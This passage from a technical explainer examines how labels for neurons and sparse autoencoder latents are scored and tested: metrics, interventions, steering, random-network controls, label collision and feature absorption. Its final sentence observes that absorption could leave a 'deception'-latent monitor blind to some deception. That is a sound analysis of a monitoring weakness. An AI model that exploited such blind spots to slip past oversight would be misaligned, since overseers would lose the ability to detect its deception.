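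In a second experiment, the researchers used units whose meaning they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and checked how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, and recall 0.67. This is good evidence for preferring correlation when a human word fits the unit. However, output neurons are a favourable case, since people chose their classes before training. The experiment provides little evidence about units for which the best available word is a loose fit, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe their two checks as necessary rather than sufficient.

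### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Few datasets come with annotations for a label like "questions that ask for an explanation of how something works", so researchers usually get the concept vector from a language model, which reads the label and judges each input against it. There are three common ways to do this.

Simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, correlates the model's predicted activation for each token with the real one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two methods that take less compute. In detection scoring, the model reads whole texts and picks out those that should activate the latent. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those are the tokens that activated the latent. In all three methods, the model's answers serve as $c$. Detection doesn't test which tokens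 activate the latent, so a label that names the topic of a text but not the activating word can do well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

EleutherAI also treats a label as a classifier of activations. By that standard, the label "stop" has perfect recall but poor precision for a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't".

The choice of inputs affects whether a test reveals a label's poor precision. Bills and colleagues ran simulation scoring with top-and-random sampling, in which half of the texts strongly activated the neuron and half came from the dataset at random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this sampling undermines an otherwise good metric. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell for 99.9% of real units with uniform sampling but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling.

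*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the 2023 audit by Jing Huang and colleagues, has a simple calculation that explains why. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses five strongly activating texts and five random ones. None of the five strongly activating texts has to contain "2001", so the error will come to light only if one of the random texts does. If a fraction $p$ of all texts contain "2001", the chance of that is

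$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5%, so the label would get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

To find such errors, Huang and colleagues tested labels on inputs chosen to expose them. They sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it. In the convention used here, the labels' average precision was 0.64 and their average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled "color-related words" was active on "violet" but not on "magenta".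 Among these labels, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues also had to decide what each label covered before they could test it. One of GPT-4's labels, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", so readers have to decide for themselves where the concept ends. The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of their test sets, so the error rates apply only to the part of each label that they could interpret clearly. They suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing such descriptions.

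These results are about labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for a model from 2019, but newer methods can repeat the sampling mistake. Suppose a detection test for a text version of the pet neuron uses 50 sentences about pets and 50 random sentences, one of which mentions a bear. The label "animal" will give the right answer for 99 of the 100. If the second group were 50 sentences about bears, monkeys and flamingos, the same label would be right only half the time.

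Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, recommend choosing the non-activating sentences in this second way. They report that automatically written labels for latents tend to be too broad and to neglect polysemanticity. They test labels on sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent, which makes broad labels fail more often. They also divide each label into separate components, so that it can cover a latent with several meanings, and have the explainer revise its draft over several rounds, branching into alternatives. Both changes improved the labels.

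A researcher can also write inputs meant to break a label. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that might be labelled "reasoning" because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. They inserted tokens associated with each latent into text with no reasoning in it, to see whether the tokens alone would activate it. They also had a language model search for counterexamples, including versions of the most strongly activating reasoning texts that no longer activated the latent. They conclude that sparse autoencoders can favour simple cues that accompany reasoning. If a latent responds to words like "wait" and "therefore" in any text, "reasoning" is the wrong label, even though it would fit nearly all of the latent's top examples.

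SAGE, a system by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), automates this kind of search by proposing several labels for a latent, designing experiments to test them, and revising them based on the activations. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures, without using labels, how reliably a latent activates on new texts that resemble its activating examples. This can show that a latent responds less consistently than a simple label would suggest. High scores on the standard tests also need a separate control, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as trained ones.

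### The same meaning in another script

Most people who read the label "political leaders" would expect the latent to respond to political leaders in any language the model knows. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from one alphabet to the other without loss, so both versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

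Karne ran 300 sentences and a paraphrase of each through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The study kept latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content rather than surface form. Karne then checked whether each latent was also active on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the miss rate, the share of cases in which the latent was not active. In NeuronEval's terms, this estimates one minus the precision.

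| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic Serbian almost five times as often as reworded English. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Serbian, because Karne chose latents that were active on English and Russian versions of the same sentences. Comparing Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin script avoids this problem. The two miss rates were about equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 the Cyrillic rate was 1.35 times the Latin rate (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Meaning cannot explain that difference. Karne suggests that the cause is training data, since Serbian makes up about 0.2% of web pages in Common Crawl, a large public web archive,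 and most of it is probably in Latin script.

In one of the missed cases, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on its Cyrillic Serbian version. But Karne read activations only at the last token of each sentence. The latent may have been active on the skier's name and inactive by the end, so a monitor that checked every token might miss fewer cases than the table suggests.

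The results also depend more on the latents than on the wording of the labels. Two different labelling models produced nearly identical ratios between the scripts, and removing the filter for content labels changed almost nothing. The latents carry some meaning across languages. For an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, the sets of active latents had an average IoU of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. "Political leaders" may therefore accurately describe what a latent mostly responds to and still mislead someone who uses the latent to search Serbian text. Drawing the top examples from several languages, as Karne proposes, would at least make it possible for the explainer to detect the gap.

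### Testing a unit by removing or replacing its activation

Comparing a unit's label with its activations does not show whether later layers use the unit. To test this, researchers change the unit's activation and compare the network's outputs. In ablation, they remove the unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. In an interchange intervention, they replace the activation with the one the unit had on a different input.

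Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL labels with interchange interventions. To test a neuron labelled "years", for example, they run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They designed similar tasks for labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital.

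In each task, the researchers replaced the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting with those that had the best-scoring GPT-4 labels for the concept. On most tasks, this changed the answers no more often than replacing random neurons. Choosing neurons by their number labels worked better than chance, but far worse than simply picking the neurons whose activity correlated best with the relevant tokens. The researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

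These labels would therefore not have helped someone edit what GPT-2 XL knows about capitals. Some of them may still have been accurate. If several hundred neurons represent the year together, replacing one will not change the answer, even if its label describes it well. This explanation fits the finding that, in the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

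More recent ablation studies test small sets of latents and compare them with matched controls. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that help the model follow rules given in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary answers to arbitrary trigger words. For example, the model might have to answer "find" when "produce" and "smell" appear in a list. For one autoencoder, nine latents were active on at least 90% of such prompts. Removing these nine at the last position of the prompt cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

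The second figure is needed because the first alone might only show that disturbing this layer makes the model fail. The controls make it reasonable to say that the nine latents matter for this task. But they don't justify a label for any single latent, because the researchers removed all nine together and selected them only for being active on the right prompts.

Testing latents by ablating them one at a time can produce many false positives. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 3,300 even if none had any effect. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes a procedure that limits the share of flagged latents that are false positives. It compares pairs of runs with and without the latent, and researchers can stop collecting data at any point without making false positives more likely.

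### Labels for what a unit does to the output

The Neuronpedia latent that is active on one token in 9,000 has two labels, "Russian words written in a Cyrillic script" and "Cyrillic characters primarily used in the Serbian language". The tokens it promotes include the letters к, л, и, н and м. Both languages use these letters, so they support "Cyrillic" but do not help choose between Russian and Serbian. The latent also promotes the English word "dimension". A label based on these tokens would probably be "Cyrillic letters", with "dimension" left out as noise.

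Listing the tokens a latent promotes takes little compute, but the list is only a prediction of what the latent does, and checking it requires an intervention. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring to do this. The model writes continuations with and without the latent strengthened, and a label scores well if the change in the text makes the label more plausible to another language model. According to the paper's abstract, this method explains latents that input-based scores miss.

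Hoang and colleagues cite work by Arad and others (2025) that distinguishes two kinds of latents. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, and output features have an effect on the model's output that people can understand. If a latent fits only one of these descriptions well, a single phrase is unlikely to describe both the text it responds to and its effect on the output. A low score on a test of one is then no reason to discard a label written for the other.

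Some latents affect the output in ways that no fixed list of tokens would capture. Hoang and colleagues call a latent "value-like" if it is tied to stable information, such as a city's country, and "pointer-like" if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their copying tasks, the prompt is a string of random words in which "enlarged" follows a certain phrase. When the phrase appears again at the end, the model should answer "enlarged". A latent that helps with this should promote "enlarged" here and some other word in the next prompt.

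To measure such effects, they compared the logits with and without latent $j$ in each context $c$:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits}(\text{reconstruction without } j) - \text{logits}(\text{full reconstruction})$$

Both runs use the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction error cannot explain the difference between them. Removing a latent always subtracts the same direction from the activations, scaled by the latent's value, but later layers can turn that into a different change in the logits in each context. The researchers therefore asked whether a latent's $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ pointed the same way across contexts.

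The latents very rarely had a single consistent direction. Across three autoencoders and four tasks that depend on rules or examples in the prompt, the researchers selected latents in 239 cases. Three of these had a single consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few dimensions. The value-like latents came from a task about which country a city is in, and 10,632 of them had enough data to analyse. Of these, 25 had a single consistent direction. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% had effects organised along a small number of dimensions.

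These counts depend on cut-offs that Hoang and colleagues chose, and the experiments cover one layer of one small model. In most of the remaining cases the method found no clear pattern, but one may still exist. Still, the results cast some doubt on labels of the form "makes the model say France". Such a label is accurate only if the latent pushes the output in roughly the same direction every time, and that seems to be uncommon even among latents selected for their role in facts about countries.

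A better label for a pointer-like latent would name its operation, such as "repeats the word that followed this phrase earlier". A researcher could test this label by ablating the latent and checking whether the probability of the correct word falls in each prompt, whichever word that is. The latent would seem to have no describable effect in a test for one set of promoted tokens.

### What a successful steering test leaves open

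Steering replaces an activation vector $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the unit's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the unit is labelled "plural nouns", and steering changes the model's continuation of "The farmer looked at the" from "sky" to "cows". This result fits the label, but it also fits "farm animals". To decide between the two labels, the researcher needs a prompt for which they predict different outputs, such as "In the drawer she found some". "Gloves" would support "plural nouns", while "hay" would support "farm animals".

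If "plural nouns" keeps doing best in such comparisons, and random directions of the same length do not have the same effect, the researcher has good evidence that the direction can make the model write plural nouns, which is useful for controlling the output. The claim holds for the prompts and values of $\alpha$ tested and may not extend far beyond them. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the effect of steering varied with the wording of the prompt and was sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended.

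Successful steering does not show what normally activates the unit. A unit that promotes plural nouns might respond to words such as "several" and "many", which come before them. Its output-based label would be "plural nouns", but its input-based label would be something like "words for quantities". Likewise, if steering with a direction labelled "desperate" makes a model's text sound desperate, that supports the label only as a description of the direction's effect on the output.

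If steering a unit makes plural nouns more likely, that does not show that the model relies on the unit when nobody is steering. To check that, a researcher can repeat the test at values the unit normally takes, and ablate the unit on texts where it is active. If ablation makes plural nouns less likely in those texts, the unit contributes to predicting them under normal conditions. If ablation has no effect, the model may not be using the unit, or other units may be compensating for its removal.

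A failed steering test is also ambiguous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (the reasoning study under its conference title) reports that steering with "reasoning" latents barely changed performance on benchmarks. Latents that detect reasoning accurately but do not produce it could give the same result. The evidence against the label "reasoning" comes mainly from the study's other experiments, where inserting tokens and rewriting texts separated the latents' activity from the reasoning it was supposed to indicate.

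## High scores from random networks and labels shared by many units

The tests so far compare a label with one unit in one trained network. To judge how much a good score reveals about that network, a researcher can repeat the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing, which shows what scores to expect from the text alone. They can also count how many other units have the same label.

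### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random control on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five versions of each of five model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

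| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting values, before any training | starting values |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | noise with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | noise of the same kind |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | noise of the same kind | learned |
| Control | learned | a new random vector every time a token occurs |

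The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream at various layers and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged them by fuzzing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoder also reconstructed the activations of the trained and random versions similarly well. Random networks did worse at the smallest size, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier study that Heap and colleagues cite, in which label scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

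The paper shows the average scores only in plots, but its appendix gives individual scores for a random sample of latents from Pythia 6.9B, two from each of eight layers. The table averages these scores for three versions. The last column gives entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens and is zero if all the activation falls on one token.

| Version | Score, all 16 latents | Score, last two sampled layers | Entropy, last two sampled layers |
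|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.08 |

Sixteen latents are too few to rank the versions, and the last two columns are based on only four each. But the entropy column agrees with Heap and colleagues' results from the full samples. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network, so later latents depended less on any single token, but it stayed low in the random networks. One random network had a latent for the ampersand that scored 1.000, and another had a latent for the word "vegetables" that scored 0.960.

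Latents with both high entropy and a high score appeared only in the trained network. One scored 0.900 with a label about parts of surnames. Its examples highlight pieces of "Dunham", "Jolie" and "Colman", all surnames of actresses, so the latent may be more specific than its label.

A simple latent, such as the one for the ampersand, is easier to label than a complex one, which helps explain how a random network can score as well as a trained one. In the trained network, all five printed examples for one latent in a late layer mention Procter & Gamble, but its label describes short fragments of words and scored only 0.713. The explainer seems to have missed a pattern that most people would notice, and the low score reflects that mistake.

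Label scores also depended only weakly on the quality of the autoencoder. For Pythia 1B, the researchers trained very small autoencoders that allowed only four active latents at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, yet the labels for their latents scored about as well.

### Why a random network has units that people can name

A random network has not learned what vegetables are, but it receives the same input vector every time the word "vegetables" appears. The word is also rare, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to find directions that are rarely active. If the network's layers preserve some trace of that vector, the autoencoder can find it, and the explainer will receive a list of texts about vegetables.

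For a single layer of weights, it is easy to show that the trace survives. Suppose the input is a sum of a few feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ with strengths $z_i$, most of them zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$, random or trained, gives

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{W}\sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i z_i\,(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}_i)$$

A random matrix changes the directions but not the strengths. In the earlier colour example, it would move the arrows for red, green and blue, but a yellow would still be one part of the new red arrow plus one part of the new green. An autoencoder could find the new arrows about as easily as the old ones, unless the matrix squashed them together.

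Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with a ReLU. The outputs still looked like sparse mixtures. Even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, the outputs were nearly as easy to describe sparsely as those from structured inputs. Random networks may thus create some of this structure as well as preserve it, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

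The control version supports the explanation based on stable token vectors. It has all of Pythia's trained weights, but each token gets a different vector at every occurrence, and its labels score at chance, whereas networks with random weights and stable vectors score well. The comparison is imperfect because the trained network in the control also receives inputs unlike any in its training data. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the data in the way that words are.

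The label "vegetables" is accurate as an input-based label for a latent in a random network, but its score does not show that the network learned anything about vegetables. Similar average scores for trained and random networks also do not show that all the labels for a trained network are this trivial. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained transformers beyond what they find in random ones. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling pipeline.

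Someone who relies on a label can check whether the latent responds to only one token. A random network could produce the same pattern, so that activity alone is no evidence of learned computation. The random control gives much less reason for doubt if the latent responds to many different tokens that share a meaning and the label predicts which ones.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, uses a different control. The network, usually Gemma 2 2B, is fully trained, but part of the autoencoder stays random. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stay fixed at their random starting values. In another, the "soft-frozen" decoder, training can change these directions, but their cosine similarity to the starting values must remain at least 0.8. In a third, the encoder's directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts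 only the decoder and each latent's activation threshold.

The researchers had GPT-4o mini label 200 latents per autoencoder and then predict which of 100 texts activated each one. For one common design, labels scored an average of 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. The table gives three other measures for the same design. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent predicts a concept such as a text's topic, with chance at 0.5. In causal editing, the researchers swap latent values to change one fact and leave others alone, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language is spoken in Paris.

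| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across the designs, layers and models tested. The paper's abstract describes the baselines as matching trained autoencoders, which is too strong for most of this table. The differences in probing were often small, though, and a researcher who saw only a probing accuracy of 0.69 would have no reason to suspect that the decoder was random.

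The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its limit leaves considerable room for learning. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $\mathbf{w}_0$ is nearly perpendicular to any given feature direction $\mathbf{f}$, but the rule permits $0.8\,\mathbf{w}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{f}$, which has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to the feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces this similarity to about 0.3. The causal editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the extra room explains little of that result. The paper does not report label scores under the tighter limit.

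The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for input-based labels, because the encoder determines which texts activate a latent and both decoder baselines still train the encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had labels scoring above 0.7. Label scores therefore fell substantially when the activation patterns were random, although some random patterns were still easy to name.

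The researchers also tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has found the right directions. They generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent, so an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and miss most of the rare ones. The researchers describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

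### 101 latents called "plural nouns"

A label may pass every random control and still fit many units in the same network. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted shared labels in a public collection that people had written for 722 latents from autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 593 of the latents (82%) shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" appeared 101 times. McCann calls this sharing of labels descriptive collision, and it is the reverse of polysemanticity.

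McCann measures the problem in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of candidates. Suppose there are four units, two labelled "plural nouns", one "she" and one "dates". Identifying a unit picked at random takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The label "she" or "dates" identifies the unit completely, while "plural nouns" leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Half of the units are labelled "plural nouns", so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the labels resolve 1.5 of the 2 bits, or 75%.

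The general formula subtracts the average remaining uncertainty from the total. With $N$ units, of which $n_a$ have the label $a$, the labels resolve

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

For 722 latents, the total uncertainty is 9.50 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 2.85, so the labels resolve 6.65 bits, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to guessing among about seven latents. The label "plural nouns" contributes $(101/722) \times \log_2 101$, or 0.93 bits, about a third of the remaining uncertainty.

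The 70% figure measures how well labels identify individual latents, not how accurate the labels are, and all 101 labels could be correct. Ignoring collisions inflates the reported interpretability of latents, as McCann claims, only if a label is expected to pick out a single latent. Researchers can already do that with the layer and index number. The ambiguity matters when someone explains a behaviour in words. "The model uses its plural-noun latent to choose 'are' over 'is'" doesn't specify which of 101 latents is meant, and they need not all do the same thing.

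Some repetition is to be expected, because several layers can carry the same property and the autoencoder at each of them could find a latent for it. Of the 106 labels that occurred more than once, 60 appeared in at least two layers. McCann acknowledges that such repetition may reveal something about the model. According to the abstract, "plural nouns" spans 18 layers, but a table in the paper lists 18 combinations of layer and component, such as the residual stream or attention output at a given layer.

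Repeated labels within the same layer and component are harder to explain this way. Ten latents labelled "she" came from a single layer and component, as did nine labelled "he". If the ten "she" latents respond to different uses of the word, the label omits what distinguishes them.

The people who wrote the labels knew about some of these differences. Their notes on various "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and predicting "are" or "were". The count ignores these notes, so it makes the labelling look less informative than it was. But it also treats "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms", which together cover 41 latents, as three different labels, though few readers could say how their meanings differ.

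### A score for telling similar latents apart

Detection scoring compares a label only with its own latent's activity. McCann points out that two latents with the same label and the same pattern of activity must therefore get the same score, which cannot reveal that the label fits both. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a latent with its closest neighbours:

1. For latent $f$, find the $k$ other latents whose activating texts overlap most with its own.
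2. For each neighbour $g$, sample pairs of texts, one that activates $f$ but not $g$ and one that activates $g$ but not $f$.
3. Give a language model the label for $f$ and have it estimate, for each text, the probability that $f$ is active.
4. Count how often the text that really activates $f$ gets the higher estimate, and average over the neighbours.

If $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in recipes, one pair might be "the polynomials have" and "chop the onions". The label "plural nouns" doesn't help the judge choose between them, so it should score around 0.5, while "plural nouns in mathematical writing" should score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs each, McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much computation as detection scoring. The formula also needs a rule for ties, because it currently counts equal estimates as failures. A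 judge that always gave both texts the same probability would produce a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

The score addresses a real weakness, but it is undefined when $f$ and $g$ are active on exactly the same texts, because step 2 then finds no pairs. McCann proves that detection scoring cannot tell the two latents apart in this case either. No description of the activating texts could separate them, though they might differ in their effects on the output. When the latents respond to different texts, detection scoring with similar non-activating texts would also show that the label fails to distinguish them, but McCann's method finds such texts automatically.

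McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share it. A label with a score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009 if 101 latents shared it. This penalty is easy to avoid, because rewording one latent's label as "nouns in the plural" would restore its full score without adding any information. It would also lower the scores of accurate labels when several layers represent the same property. McCann has not yet tried either method with a language model as judge.

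### Where the 722 labels came from

The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks and colleagues traced circuits, small groups of latents that jointly produce a behaviour. One behaviour was subject–verb agreement, which *RelP* (2025) describes as a test of whether a model matches a verb's form to the grammatical number of its subject. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) cites autoencoder work that found agreement circuits of fewer than 250 nodes in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, the two models in McCann's collection.

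A researcher studying agreement will mostly label latents that affect agreement, and many of those will concern singular and plural. The labels fit this explanation, since 13 of the 15 most common contain "singular" or "plural", and these 13 cover 307 latents, or 43% of the collection. The "she" and "he" latents may have another origin. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks et al. also had a person judge which latents were irrelevant to a classifier's task, and latents for gender would be obvious candidates.

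The collection is therefore a poor guide to how often labels repeat among randomly chosen latents. McCann partly accepts this, attributing Gemma's higher rate of repetition largely to the many labelled latents in "the same conceptual region". The sample is more representative for people who study circuits, because they also select latents for their role in one behaviour and need to know how those latents differ.

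The paper also calls for caution because it is a preprint by a single independent researcher and its counts do not quite add up. It reports 470 latents for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, a total of 747, but mentions only one duplicate to explain the reduction to 722. The discrepancy would not change the overall result, since "plural nouns" would still account for more than an eighth of 747 latents.

It is unknown whether units share automatic labels more or less often than human labels. McCann expects more sharing, because explainer models are given fewer examples and are pushed to produce labels that score well. EleutherAI reports that explanations by language models resemble those by people, which gives some reason to expect similar problems. But the human labels averaged only three words, and longer automatic labels will rarely match word for word, though they can still match in meaning. In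 the appendix by Heap and colleagues, for example, the label for one latent from a random network begins "Various nouns of different types", and the label for another begins "Various nouns, including proper nouns". McCann's method would count these as distinct.

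## Whether the chosen unit is the right thing to name

If 101 latents share the label "plural nouns", the labels may be too coarse. Or the autoencoders may have split a few features into 101 latents, and more precise labels would mostly describe how they were split. The units depend partly on the dictionary size, sparsity penalty strength and random seed that researchers choose, although people who rely on a label usually assume that its unit is a stable part of the network.

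### When one latent becomes several

Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents. A small autoencoder might have a single latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies it using the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is not in dispute. The paper reports that one Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has two latents for the letter L, one active on tokens starting with "l" and the other on tokens starting with "L".

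To detect splits automatically, they trained a probe to recognise a letter from the best single latent, then from the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. The second latent clearly raised the score for L but hardly changed it for N.

Splitting does little harm to labels, since "starts with lowercase l" can be accurate, but it means that the size of the dictionary helps determine which concepts get a name. The narrower latents may not be basic components either. In work cited by Chanin and colleagues, Bussmann and others trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first and broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

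### How a general latent loses specific cases

Absorption does more damage. It can occur whenever one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and "short" along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{c}$, both of length 1. The activation vector is then $\mathbf{p}$ on "sand" and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ on "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors exactly:

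| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | $\mathbf{p}$ | $\mathbf{p}$ |
| Direction of latent 2 | $\mathbf{c}$ | $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Latents on "sand" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Latents on "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| L0 penalty on "short", $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| L1 penalty on "short", $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Both penalties are lower for the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short". Setting the encoder's row for latent 1 to $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$ is enough to produce this pattern, since the latent's value is then 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short".

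Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a small experiment with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four latents. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made the second feature occur only when the first did. The first latent still had the right decoder direction, but it stopped activating when the second feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the first feature. The second latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the first and second features, as in the table.

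### "Starts with S", except "short"

In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained a probe for each letter and looked for the autoencoder latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. None of the autoencoders matched the probes at recognising first letters. In layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 was active instead, and also on variants such as "SHORT".

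Latent 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation on "short" was about five times that of latent 6510, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085 before ablating it.

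Both obvious labels are therefore misleading. "Starts with S" is too broad for latent 6510, and "short" describes what activates latent 1085 but omits the spelling information it supplies. A researcher who ablated only latent 6510 would see no effect on "short" and might wrongly conclude that the model was not using the word's first letter.

If latent 6510 were never active on words starting with other letters, its F1 score of 0.81 would mean that it missed about 32% of S words. (Chanin and colleagues call this low recall because they treat the latent as the classifier; in NeuronEval's convention it is low precision.) Absorption makes the latent miss the same words consistently, whereas random misses might be tolerable in a long text with plenty of other S words. The latent's top examples don't show which words it misses. Someone monitoring a model with a "deception" latent would face the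 same problem if a common kind of deception had its own latent.

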